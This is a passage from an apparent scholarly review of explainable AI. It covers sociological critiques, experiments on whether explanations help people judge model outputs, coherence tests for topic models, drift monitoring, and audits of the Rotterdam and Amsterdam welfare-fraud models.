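In finance, the lack of an explanation counted against a model. Campolo and Crawford (2020) argue in *Enchanted Determinism* that elsewhere it can benefit a model's makers. The title is their name for a way of talking about deep learning which claims that the systems are magical, in the sense that science cannot yet explain why they work, but that they can detect people's identity, emotions or character with unprecedented accuracy.

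The sociologist Max Weber thought modern science had "disenchanted" the world, because people came to believe they could in principle master everything by calculation. Deep learning consists entirely of calculation, yet Campolo and Crawford quote leading researchers who call it "magic" and "alchemy". When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, a reporter wrote of the beauty and genius of its moves, which Campolo and Crawford describe as the product of mathematical optimisation on a very large scale.

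Their argument about responsibility depends on combining the two claims. The makers of a system can cite its high accuracy as a reason to use it on people, then cite its mystery as an excuse when it does harm, saying they could not have known. Critics can attack the reasoning behind an ordinary decision, but a decision from such a system comes with no stated reasoning.

Campolo and Crawford's main example is a study by Wang and Kosinski, who used photographs from a dating site to predict whether people were gay or straight. A ready-made network turned each face into 4,096 numbers, which a simple classifier used to make the prediction. It scored 81% for men and 71% for women, against 61% and 54% for human judges. Wang and Kosinski suggested that the faces might reflect hormone levels before birth, and called their results consistent with that theory. Campolo and Crawford object that the study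 relies on an uninterpretable correlation being consistent with the theory, instead of on evidence for a biological mechanism.

A computer scientist could make much the same objection by asking whether this was a Clever Hans effect. People choose their own pictures for a dating site, so the classifier may have picked up grooming, pose or lighting instead of the shape of the face. Having people rate the photographs for such traits, as Ludwig and Mullainathan did with mugshots, could help test this.

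Campolo and Crawford's evidence, which consists of papers, interviews and press reports, shows how people talk but not that this talk ever helped a company escape blame. The hedge fund is a counterexample to any general rule, since its managers rejected the model because it was mysterious. The difference is probably that a fund loses money when it trades on a bad model, whereas a wrong guess about someone's sexuality harms that person and not the model's makers. The argument therefore seems most plausible for systems that classify people who are not customers and cannot easily complain.

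### Explanation as communication

In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, Esposito (2023) questions the assumption that people must be able to see how a model works before anyone can explain it. She starts from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's theory of communication. Luhmann held that each person forms their own thoughts in response to what the other says, rather than receiving the other's thoughts, and never has access to the other's mind.

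Explanations between people work the same way. If someone misses a meeting and says that the train was cancelled, their colleagues can accept the reason, look up the train or ask why they didn't call, all without knowing what happened in that person's brain. For Esposito, an explanation is a new description of what happened, produced afterwards to suit the person who asked. It succeeds if the listener understands enough to respond, object or take the matter further.

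Esposito concludes that demanding a view of a model's internal workings is a double standard, because people accept reasons from each other without any such view. This demand also creates an unnecessary choice between accurate models and simple ones, since designers can keep the accurate model and add a second process that answers questions about it. The information in the answers may differ from what the model used, and she expects that it usually will.

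This is a good description of what post-hoc methods already do. LIME, for example, explains an output with a short formula that differs from the model's own calculation. Esposito also acknowledges that a successful explanation does not guarantee that people will use the output well. A doctor may understand why a patient has a high score and still choose the wrong treatment.

### A health score that measured spending

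In *Beyond Model Interpretability*, Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue that some outputs cannot be fully explained without describing the society that produced the data. They start from an example by the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, in which a teacher announces that a class of 50 will get one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful exam and gets the A. Her good work alone does not explain the grade, because several students could have written good exams but only one could get the A. A full explanation has to include the grading rule and Mary's place in the class.

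Their main case is an algorithm that US hospitals used to decide which patients should get scarce extra care. Its designers wanted to predict need, but used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in. Smart and Kasirzadeh cite Obermeyer and colleagues, who found that care for Black patients cost on average $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

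Suppose care for a White patient costs $2,000 a year for each chronic condition, and care for a Black patient with the same conditions costs $1,800 a year less in total. Suppose also that the algorithm predicts these costs perfectly, and the hospital gives extra care to anyone whose predicted cost is above $7,500.

| Chronic conditions | Predicted cost, White patient | Extra care | Predicted cost, Black patient | Extra care |
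|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6,000 | No | $4,200 | No |
| 4 | $8,000 | Yes | $6,200 | No |
| 5 | $10,000 | Yes | $8,200 | Yes |

A Black patient must have five conditions to get extra care, while a White patient needs only four. Yet every prediction is correct, so a test on new patients would find no errors. An attribution showing that low past costs had lowered a patient's score would also be correct. The fault appears only when someone compares the scores with a measure of health, which the algorithm was not predicting.

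Smart and Kasirzadeh therefore think a complete explanation has to go beyond the model. The Black patient with four conditions has a low score because the predicted cost is low, and the score is based on cost because the designers chose to predict it. Costs are lower for equally sick Black patients because of a history of exclusion, poor access to care and underinvestment in Black communities. Explanation methods cannot supply this last part, which is about social structure.

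They make the same point with an invented hiring model that deducts 0.1 points for each year of a career break. If 40% of the women have breaks averaging two and a half years, and 10% of the men have breaks averaging one year, women lose 0.10 points on average and men lose 0.01. An attribution for one woman would correctly show how much her break lowered her score, but it would not explain why so many more women than men have breaks.

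Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias without knowing why the costs differ, by comparing scores with health records. The remedy was to predict something closer to health, and knowing why the costs differ helps in choosing that replacement. If designers switched from cost to the number of diagnosed conditions, patients who rarely see a doctor would have fewer diagnoses, and some of the bias could return. Designers who knew only that cost was a poor label would have no reason to expect this.

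The structural explanation also needs evidence from outside the algorithm, because the algorithm alone cannot show whether costs differ because of access, quality of care or something else. Each cause would call for a different response. Smart and Kasirzadeh accept that structural explanations require expertise that many engineers lack and are not always useful. Explaining why a model mistook a cat for a dog, for example, does not require an account of social structure.

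### A study of the explainers

Some sociologists study the researchers who develop explanation methods. In *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?*, Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) analysed more than 16,000 papers on explainable AI (xAI). They did the work at the CNIL, the French data protection authority, which has a practical interest in knowing what makes a good explanation.

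Berkouk and colleagues found that papers using the term "explainable AI" suddenly became more common from 2016, and that the term gradually displaced the older word "interpretability". This largely coincided with a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched in 2015 to make neural networks understandable to their users. Later papers gave further reasons for the research, such as winning users' trust and complying with European data protection law. Berkouk and colleagues infer that the field grew mainly in response to outside demands rather than around a scientific question of its own.

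Literature reviews make up at least five times as large a share of the xAI papers as of papers in comparable areas of computer science, and the reviews classify the methods in competing ways. Nearly 60% of the 100 most-cited xAI authors had published nothing on deep learning before entering the field. Of the 100 most-cited authors in AI as a whole, only 10 had written any of the xAI papers, and only one had written any of the 100 most-cited xAI papers.

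Berkouk and colleagues propose that explainable AI works as a "shield" that absorbs criticism and provides new methods in response to regulators, while the researchers who build the most powerful models carry on largely undisturbed. They stress that nobody planned this and that the idea still needs confirmation. As a sign of it, they point out that proofs of the limits of attribution seem to have had little effect on the methods researchers keep producing.

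The figures fit this hypothesis, but they also fit more ordinary ones. A young field that draws in doctors, lawyers and engineers needs many reviews to orient newcomers. It is also hard to know whether 10 out of 100 is low without the same count for another speciality, such as robotics or privacy. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, collected 5,199 papers and also found the field increasingly multidisciplinary, but presented this as a trend, not as a symptom of dependence. To test the shield hypothesis directly, researchers could look for cases where a regulator or customer dropped an objection after receiving an explanation, and check whether the explanation had resolved it.

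An earlier conference paper from the same project, *The field of explainable AI*, criticizes most of this literature for treating explanation as a technical problem rather than one about knowledge and politics. How much this criticism matters depends on where the technical and sociological accounts actually disagree.

### How the accounts differ

Computer scientists and researchers who take a sociological approach often try to explain different things. A computer scientist typically asks why one patient scored $6,200 and not $8,000. Smart and Kasirzadeh ask why Black patients score lower than equally sick White patients, and Hansen and Borch ask why a firm trusts or rejects a model. All of these answers can be true, just as a student's good exam and the grading rule both help to explain her A.

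Technical work on opacity concentrates on the scale of the models, which is one of Burrell's three sources of opacity. The fieldwork adds choices that nobody wrote down and managers who are out of practice at mathematics. A patient could read and understand a short formula and still not know why a hospital measured need in dollars.

The standards for a good explanation differ more sharply. Technical researchers judge an explanation by whether it is faithful to the model, while Esposito judges it by whether it lets the listener respond. Hedge fund managers want an explanation that gives them enough confidence to risk money. Smart and Kasirzadeh want one that shows what to change, which may be a hospital's policy rather than the model.

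Each side is right about who could have anticipated the result, but for a different type of fault. The designers of the health algorithm knew that they were predicting cost. Anyone who also knew that hospitals spend less on equally sick Black patients could have foreseen the bias without seeing the code. But social knowledge would not have revealed which of two equally useful cues a network would adopt. Lapuschkin and colleagues' two horse classifiers were trained on the same photographs, yet only one relied on the photographer's tag. The history of the collection explains why the tag was in the photographs, but the difference between the classifiers needs a technical explanation.

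This suggests a division of labour that some researchers on both sides already recommend. The legal scholar Hildebrandt, in *Qualification and Quantification in Machine Learning* (2022), argues that explanations should address the decision to treat certain data as the truth, or as relevant, instead of mapping a network's internal operations. In the health case, such an explanation would have revealed the problem. She also suggests using machine learning to find the cases that do not fit and qualitative methods to study them. The clearing bank does something similar on a small scale when it phones a client about strange trades. On the technical side, *Sensible AI* (2022) proposes designing explanations around a theory of how people in organisations make sense of events.

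### When a satisfying explanation is false

The most serious technical objection to the sociological accounts is that an explanation can satisfy a listener and still be unfaithful to the model. Suppose a bank's model rejects applicants because of their postcode, and a separate program attributes one rejection to the applicant's debts. The applicant understands the explanation, pays off the debts, applies again and is rejected again. The explanation still passes Esposito's test, because the applicant could respond to it.

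Esposito has a partial answer. She also wants explanations to give people some control over the outcome and a chance to contest it, and the false explanation gave the applicant neither. But this means that an explanation has to be true of how the model behaves, as well as understandable, even if it leaves out how the model works inside.

These two requirements are easy to confuse, and separating them removes much of the apparent conflict. The bank can check the claim about debts without examining the model's internal workings, by running the model again with the debts set to zero. If the decision stays the same, the explanation was false. A counterfactual of the kind Wachter and colleagues proposed can pass this test without describing how the model works internally. Esposito is therefore right that people do not need to see inside the model. She also claims that the explanation may rest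 on different information from the model's, but this is safe only if someone checks the explanation against the model's outputs.

Smart and Kasirzadeh share the concern about faithfulness, writing that nobody can yet prove that a post-hoc explanation reflects the true reasoning behind a prediction. They use this as one argument for looking beyond the model. Their claim is generally fair, but some narrow questions have guaranteed answers, such as why k-means put a case in one cluster and not another, or whether the bank's model would have accepted the same applicant without debts. Structural explanations also have this problem. An account of historical exclusion may be true of society but wrong for a particular model, which might be failing Black patients because of a coding error.

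Esposito's charge of a double standard is harder to dismiss, because people often give inaccurate reasons for their own decisions and others accept them. But people can usually be held to the reasons they give. If a loan officer refuses an applicant because of debts, then refuses again after the debts are paid, the applicant can point out the contradiction and a supervisor can demand an explanation. A program that generates explanations is not held to them in this way, and its fluent answers can contradict the model's decisions for years unless someone compares the two.

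## Experiments with people who must judge a model's output

An accurate explanation of a model may not help the person who reads it. To test whether it does, researchers show people a case and a model's output, give some of them an explanation as well, and compare what the groups do. The results are easy to misread because the studies measure three different things, and reports often fail to distinguish them.

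### Feeling, agreeing and being right

Some studies ask people whether they understand or trust the model. Others count how often people accept its answers, or how often they decide correctly. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Someone who accepts every answer is right 80 times. Someone who accepts 70 of the right answers and rejects 15 of the wrong ones is right 85 times, despite agreeing with the model only 75 times.

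*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports how people responded to an AI's advice with and without explanations in ordinary language. They accepted correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At these rates, if 80% of the advice were correct, explanations would raise the share of correct decisions from about 64% to 67%. If only half the advice were correct, the gain would be about one percentage point. In both cases the gain would come entirely from people accepting more advice, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

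Ratings of trust and understanding are even weaker evidence that people will make correct decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 118 people rated counterfactual images above LIME and LRP heatmaps for understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not experts, and their ratings don't show that the images would improve anyone's diagnoses. Lower trust can even be a good sign when the AI is wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* cites two studies in which clinicians trusted an AI less after it explained incorrect advice.

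### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the experiment, in which 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read case descriptions of patients with respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 randomly chosen clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The explanations were heatmaps laid over the chest X-rays.

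Some of the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model. Others came from models that the researchers had biased on purpose, such as one that predicted a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older. The heatmaps for this model highlighted features related to age, such as low bone density, that were plainly outside the lungs.

Without AI, the clinicians were correct about 73% of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps did not make up for the loss.

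The 1.5-point advantage of heatmaps with the accurate model is too small to rely on. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), each clinician saw six AI predictions. With three diagnoses per patient, each group made at most about 4,000 judgements, and even with that many, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 2 points. The 11.3-point fall is far too large to be due to chance. Heatmaps may have slightly reduced the harm from the biased models, but they did not come close to eliminating it.

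A heatmap shows only a location, so to catch the error a clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is bone, work out that the prediction may be based on the patient's age, and then distrust it. Adebayo and colleagues found much the same in an experiment with dog breeds, where people who had not been warned about false cues did not find them in the explanations.

Later medical experiments have had mixed results. In one that the imaging review describes, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% and then to 88.5%, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The review of AI-assisted decisions in medicine found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

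### A model that people can read

People might do better with a model simple enough to read directly than with post-hoc explanations such as heatmaps. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted features, including $350,000 for every bathroom. Some saw the formula and others saw only its output. In three of the experiments, the formula also used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

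People who could see the two-feature formula were clearly better at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model as a black box. On average, their estimates would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. In the first experiment, they rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but their estimates did not reflect this.

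The researchers then tested whether people would notice a mistake. They invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula priced far too high because the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. In the table, p is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if showing the formula had no effect.

| Experiment | People | Set-up | Did people who saw the formula stay closer to the wrong price? |
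|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates before meeting the model | No clear difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4, no warning | 397 | Shorter task | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| 4, with warning | 403 | Message that the apartment was unusual | No clear difference (p = 0.996) |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the formula overloaded people with numbers, so they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. Another possible cause in the first two experiments was that participants had to write down their guess of the model's price before giving their own. Those who could see the formula guessed the inflated price more accurately, which may have raised their own estimates. The effect remained in the fourth experiment, which left out this step, so the guessing cannot be the whole cause.

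In each of the first two experiments, people who had no model estimated the selling price of a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms more accurately than people who had a model. Those who saw the model's formula did worst.

Two remedies follow from the table. People can make their own estimate first, or the system can warn them about unusual cases, for instance by running an anomaly detector alongside the predictive model. The second remedy only works for cases that the detector flags. The formula was also useful to the researchers, who could see how much bathrooms added to the predicted price and therefore knew which apartment the model would misprice. A readable model can therefore help designers anticipate errors even if it makes users slower to notice them.

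### Pooling the experiments

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies in which people chose between fixed options and researchers knew the right answers. It combines the studies' results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The effects below are in standard deviations of people's performance. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 is a difference of about one percentage point.

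| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Same, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Same, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Most of the benefit seems to come from the prediction, and the explanation adds little. The best-run studies found the smallest additional benefit, and excluding the studies at high risk of bias lowers the overall figure to 0.07, with an interval that just includes zero. The effects of attributions, examples and counterfactuals did not differ significantly. Results varied somewhat between studies, though Haag traced most of the variation to five unusual results.

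In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) examined 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled the year before. They compared how well the person and the AI did together with how well the better of the two did alone. If a doctor is right 70% of the time, an AI 80% and the two together 77%, the pair is 7 points more accurate than the doctor alone but 3 points less accurate than the AI alone.

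The result depended on whether participants learned the right answer after each case. In studies with explanations but no such feedback, the person and model together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations (interval 0.11 to 0.48). With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30 standard deviations, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This may be because people need to see outcomes to learn when an explanation signals a bad prediction.

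The evidence for feedback is still weak. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any, and none assigned it at random, so studies with feedback may differ in other ways. In the first, second and fourth apartment experiments, participants saw actual selling prices during practice, yet those who could see the formula still missed the mistake. Feedback on ordinary apartments apparently did not prepare them for an unusual one.

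### When explanations helped

Some experiments found a clear benefit from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists judged skin lesions with an AI's predictions alone and with explanations added. Their accuracy, averaged over patients with and without the disease, rose from 79.9% with predictions alone (interval 77.0 to 82.6) to 82.7% with explanations (80.3 to 85.0). Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The same people took part in both phases, so practice or fatigue could also have affected the comparison. Haag's meta-analysis excludes studies of this type for a similar reason.

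*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests that explanations help more in some tasks than others because of how much they can add to what people already know. It re-analyses two experiments on this basis. In one, people had to spot deceptive texts, and all three types of explanation improved their decisions. Few people know which words suggest a lie, so the explanations could tell them something new. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations barely helped. Most readers can already tell a complaint from a compliment, so highlighting the angry words gives them almost no new information.

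Explanations may also help people decide when to leave a task to the model. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments in which domain experts made repeated predictions, with rewards at stake, and could delegate any of them to an AI. Experts who first received an explanation of how the AI generally made its predictions became better at judging their own ability, and they delegated more often and more effectively. Explanations may suit this use better than checking a single output, because the expert doesn't have to find the flaw in a particular case.

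No single condition clearly explains these successes. The most plausible common condition is that the explanation gave people useful information they did not already have, about either the case or their own limits. Feedback is a promising second condition. The kind of advice participants received may also matter. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit, but all the advice in the experiment was correct, so an explanation that only made people more likely to follow advice would also have improved their accuracy.

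### The word that does not belong

Topic models have no right answer to compare a person's decision with, but researchers can still test whether people recognise a theme in a model's topics. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced the word intrusion test for this purpose. The test takes the five most probable words of a topic and adds an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another. People see the six words in random order and pick the one that does not belong.

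People see six words and try to find the intruder, a word added to those the model grouped into a topic. Nearly everyone picks "apple" from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, but people can only guess when the words are car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire. A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder, so guessing gives a score of about one in six. In one topic made up mostly of political words, seven out of eight people chose "taxis", which the model had placed in the topic, instead of the intruder.

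The researchers fitted three models to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics. Eight people did each task. The researchers also measured statistical fit, which is how well each model predicted the words of articles that were not used to fit it. The correlated topic model, which allows topics to occur together, usually fitted best. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, the words that occurred ranked 852nd on average in its predictions, out of a vocabulary of 15,273. For LDA, the topic model that Bechmann and Bowker used on Facebook posts, they ranked 930th on average.

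Yet people found the intruder least often in the correlated model's topics, and LDA usually did best. The test may be partly responsible, because if a model has separate but related topics for banks and for house prices, an intruder from one will not look out of place in the other. Even so, the result showed that an analyst who chooses the best-fitting model may get topics that are harder to read.

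The test also requires less of people than an analyst's real task does. Finding the intruder shows that the other words belong together, but people don't have to name the theme, and two people could pass even if they would name it differently. The test doesn't measure how much of the collection the topics cover, either.

### Automatic scores and language models as judges

Paying people to judge every topic is expensive, so most researchers use an automatic coherence score instead. Many such scores build on how often two words occur together compared with what chance would give:

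NPMI(x, y) = log[ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] / −log p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of texts, or of short stretches of text, that contain word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both words. Suppose "goal" and "match" each occur in 100 of 1,000 texts. If they occur together in 10, the number expected by chance, the score is 0. If they occur together in 50, it is about 0.54, and if they always occur together, it is 1.

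Researchers dispute how well these scores stand in for people. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, recount that Lau and colleagues found a moderate correlation with word intrusion in 2014, using news and Wikipedia, while Hoyle and colleagues showed in 2021 that the agreement was inconsistent. Prouteau's team then tried a specialised collection, 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals. Five philosophy students did 330 intrusion tasks, each with four topic words and one intruder, so guessing would score 0.20. These are the results for three of the six types of model:

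| Model | Coherence score | Share of intruders found |
|---|---|---|
| Top2Vec | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.69 |
| CFMF | 0.69 to 0.72 | 0.80 |
| BERTopic | 0.52 to 0.62 | 0.90 |

Among these three, the order is reversed. The intruders were harder to spot for some models' topics than for others', but BERTopic still came first and Top2Vec last after a correction for this. With five judges and wide margins of error, the smaller differences between models mean little. The ranking also depended on the human test, since Top2Vec did best when five other students had to say whether eight words came from one topic or two. Prouteau and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence may be a poor guide to what readers in a specialised field find coherent. This is a good reason to try a small human test before trusting a score on unfamiliar material.

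Language models are now a cheaper substitute for the human judges. Prouteau and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues (2025) that uses them for word intrusion and for rating coherence. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) compared several models with people on a related task, rating how well summarised themes matched the original texts. The models' ratings agreed reasonably well with people's but better with each other's, and the models sometimes gave full marks where people noticed that a theme was incomplete. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that either is right, since both may miss the same things. Today's models are much stronger than the ones in that comparison and may make fewer such mistakes. But they could still recognise a theme that the intended readers would miss, so a topic meant for people needs at least a sample of human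 judgements.

### Short tasks and working overseers

According to Berger and colleagues, the typical study of people working with AI is one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Such an experiment is good for showing that a presentation changes behaviour. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues randomly assigned who saw the formula, so they could show that the formula itself made people worse at correcting the error. A designer should not assume that a display will work in a busy ward if it confuses attentive people who have nothing else to do.

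The size of an effect is much harder to carry over to a workplace. The apartment participants earned between $1.00 and $2.50 and lost nothing by being wrong. They also saw the strange apartments at or near the end, in most cases so that an early mistake would not reduce their trust in the model. A radiologist would encounter errors at unpredictable times over several years and might grow suspicious of the model or stop checking it altogether, changes that a half-hour experiment cannot show.

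Even experiments with professionals may not reflect how they normally work. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* reports that some participants may have rushed the questionnaire, and that its invented patients lacked the visible signs of illness a clinician would observe at the bedside. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians had only a written case and an X-ray. At work they could have examined the patient or asked a colleague, much as the clearing bank's risk team phones a client about strange trades. With these resources, overseers might catch more errors than the experiments suggest, although time pressure and long runs of correct advice might have the opposite effect.

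This gap matters because some laws rely on human overseers to catch a model's mistakes. A more informative experiment would follow overseers for months in their ordinary work, mix in a few cases with known errors, and randomly assign who gets explanations and who learns the outcomes. It would have to count both the errors they miss and the good advice they reject.

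## Monitoring, audits and court rulings on deployed systems

A fault that an overseer misses in a single case may be obvious in statistics on thousands of cases. Organisations therefore often monitor the models they run by recording some quantity every week or month and investigating if it moves too far. They can track the inputs, the scores, the attributions, or the error rate once outcomes are known. The faults they can detect depend heavily on which of these they track.

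### What a drift alarm measures

Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether the people they score have changed. It sorts the values of a feature or score into bins and compares each bin's share of cases with its share in an earlier period:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose half of the people who applied for a benefit last year had recently moved house, and this year 60% have. The movers contribute 0.1 × ln(0.6 / 0.5) = 0.018, and the others contribute −0.1 × ln(0.4 / 0.5) = 0.022, so the index is about 0.04. Both terms are positive because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so changes in different bins cannot cancel. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 are stable and values above 0.25 indicate a large shift.

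The formula contains neither the model nor the outcomes. For example, suppose a model gives movers a 0.3 risk of a faulty application and everyone else a 0.1 risk, and both were accurate last year. The table compares two possible changes. Its attributions are SHAP values with last year's applicants as the reference.

| | Last year | More people move | The link reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who moved | 50% | 60% | 50% |
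| PSI | | 0.04 | 0 |
| Average score | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Average attribution to moving | 0 | +0.02 | 0 |
| Faulty applications, movers | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Faulty applications, others | 10% | 10% | 30% |

The index, the scores and the attributions all change when more people move, although the model is as accurate as before. If the link between moving and faulty applications reverses but the inputs stay the same, the model is badly wrong and none of these measures changes. This is because a fixed model's scores and attributions depend only on the inputs and the reference data. The overall share of faulty applications also stays at 20%, so the failure shows up only when someone compares outcomes for movers and non-movers.

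Tracking attributions can help to sort drift alarms. If a model has hundreds of features, some will drift every month, and attributions show which of those shifts affect the scores. After retraining, though, attributions may change only because the new model relies on a different feature from a correlated pair.

The index can also miss a change in how features combine, because analysts usually compute it for one feature at a time. In the town where income and postcode matched perfectly, the match could disappear while each feature kept its old distribution. Checking every combination is rarely practical, since 15 yes-or-no features have 32,768 combinations and most bins would be empty.

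### When outcomes arrive late or not at all

Error rates can show that a correlation no longer holds, but often only for some cases. A welfare office mostly learns the truth only about people it investigates. If the office in the example investigates only movers, the share of faulty applications among those it checks will fall from 30% to 10%. Its managers might conclude that people were making fewer mistakes, when the mistakes had shifted to applicants whom nobody checks. Investigating a small random sample would show whether mistakes had become rarer or shifted, but it would trouble some people without any reason to suspect them.

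A clustering may have no later outcome to check it against. Its operators can track the size of each group and how far cases lie from the centres, but these measures depend only on the inputs. Monitoring the inputs would reveal that durations were being recorded in weeks instead of fortnights, because the values would double, but it could not show that a customer segment no longer predicts what people buy.

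Anomaly detectors can be only partly checked, because someone can check the alarms but not the cases that raised none. When smoother pictures made the factory detector miss more defects, its anomaly scores fell, but better products could also have lowered them. Regularly testing the detector on products with known defects would show whether it was missing defects, at least of those types.

### Rotterdam: journalists test the model itself

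Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a predictive model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Some investigations involved home visits, and people could lose their benefits over small errors. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes how the investigative newsroom obtained and tested the model.

Getting the materials took nearly two years of records requests and negotiation. The city handed over the code and the finished model but refused to release the training data. It sent charts of the variables instead, and the journalists found that the file behind the charts contained the real records, without names.

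The model combined 500 decision trees and 315 variables, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The journalists tested it by changing one variable at a time. For example, they made two copies of the data, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and scored both. The model was 1.25 times as likely to rate people high-risk when they were listed as female instead of male, and 2.2 times as likely when they were listed as having poor Dutch instead of good Dutch.

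The journalists also compared the scores of real groups and found that parents were over-represented among high scores by a factor of almost 1.7. When they gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the factor was 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from other variables associated with parenthood, such as past relationships. The smaller figure is relevant to an engineer deciding whether to delete the variable, while the larger one describes the disparity for parents who face investigation.

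These tests don't depend on an attribution method, but like SHAP's free mixing of values, they can create profiles of unlikely people, such as someone over 60 with a young child. The results were mostly similar on artificial data designed to resemble the real records.

The audit could not show whether the model was wrong about women more often than about men, because the city withheld the outcomes. If one group breaks the rules more often, an accurate model should give it higher scores. Lighthouse Reports found other reasons to doubt the model. The city's own evaluation had found it only 50% better than choosing people at random. Age was by far the most important variable, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. An attribution could correctly show that being young had raised someone's score without showing how little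 data the model had on young people.

Rotterdam's code included a script to check whether groups such as women were over-represented among high scores, but staff did not use it. The city suspended the model in mid-2021 after other internal assessments found bias that the city could not remove. The journalists received the model a year later, so their detailed audit of its faults played no part in the suspension.

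### Amsterdam: a readable model fails in a live trial

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model with Smart Check, which screened new welfare applications and picked out those worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project. The city used only 15 features and left out gender, nationality and age. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from the features, so that staff could see how each feature affected the score.

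Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The city wanted the share of people wrongly flagged to be the same in every group. Instead, people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

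Whether a model looks biased also depends on the measure. These are the figures for the first model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The last measure makes the model look biased against Dutch applicants. An imperfect model generally cannot score the same for every group on all four measures if the groups differ in how often an investigation is justified. Suppose it is justified for 60 of 100 people in one group and 40 of 100 in another. In each group, a model flags half of the people who should be investigated, and a third of everyone it flags is innocent. It then wrongly flags 15 of the 40 innocent people in the first group (38%) but only 10 of the 60 in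 the second (17%).

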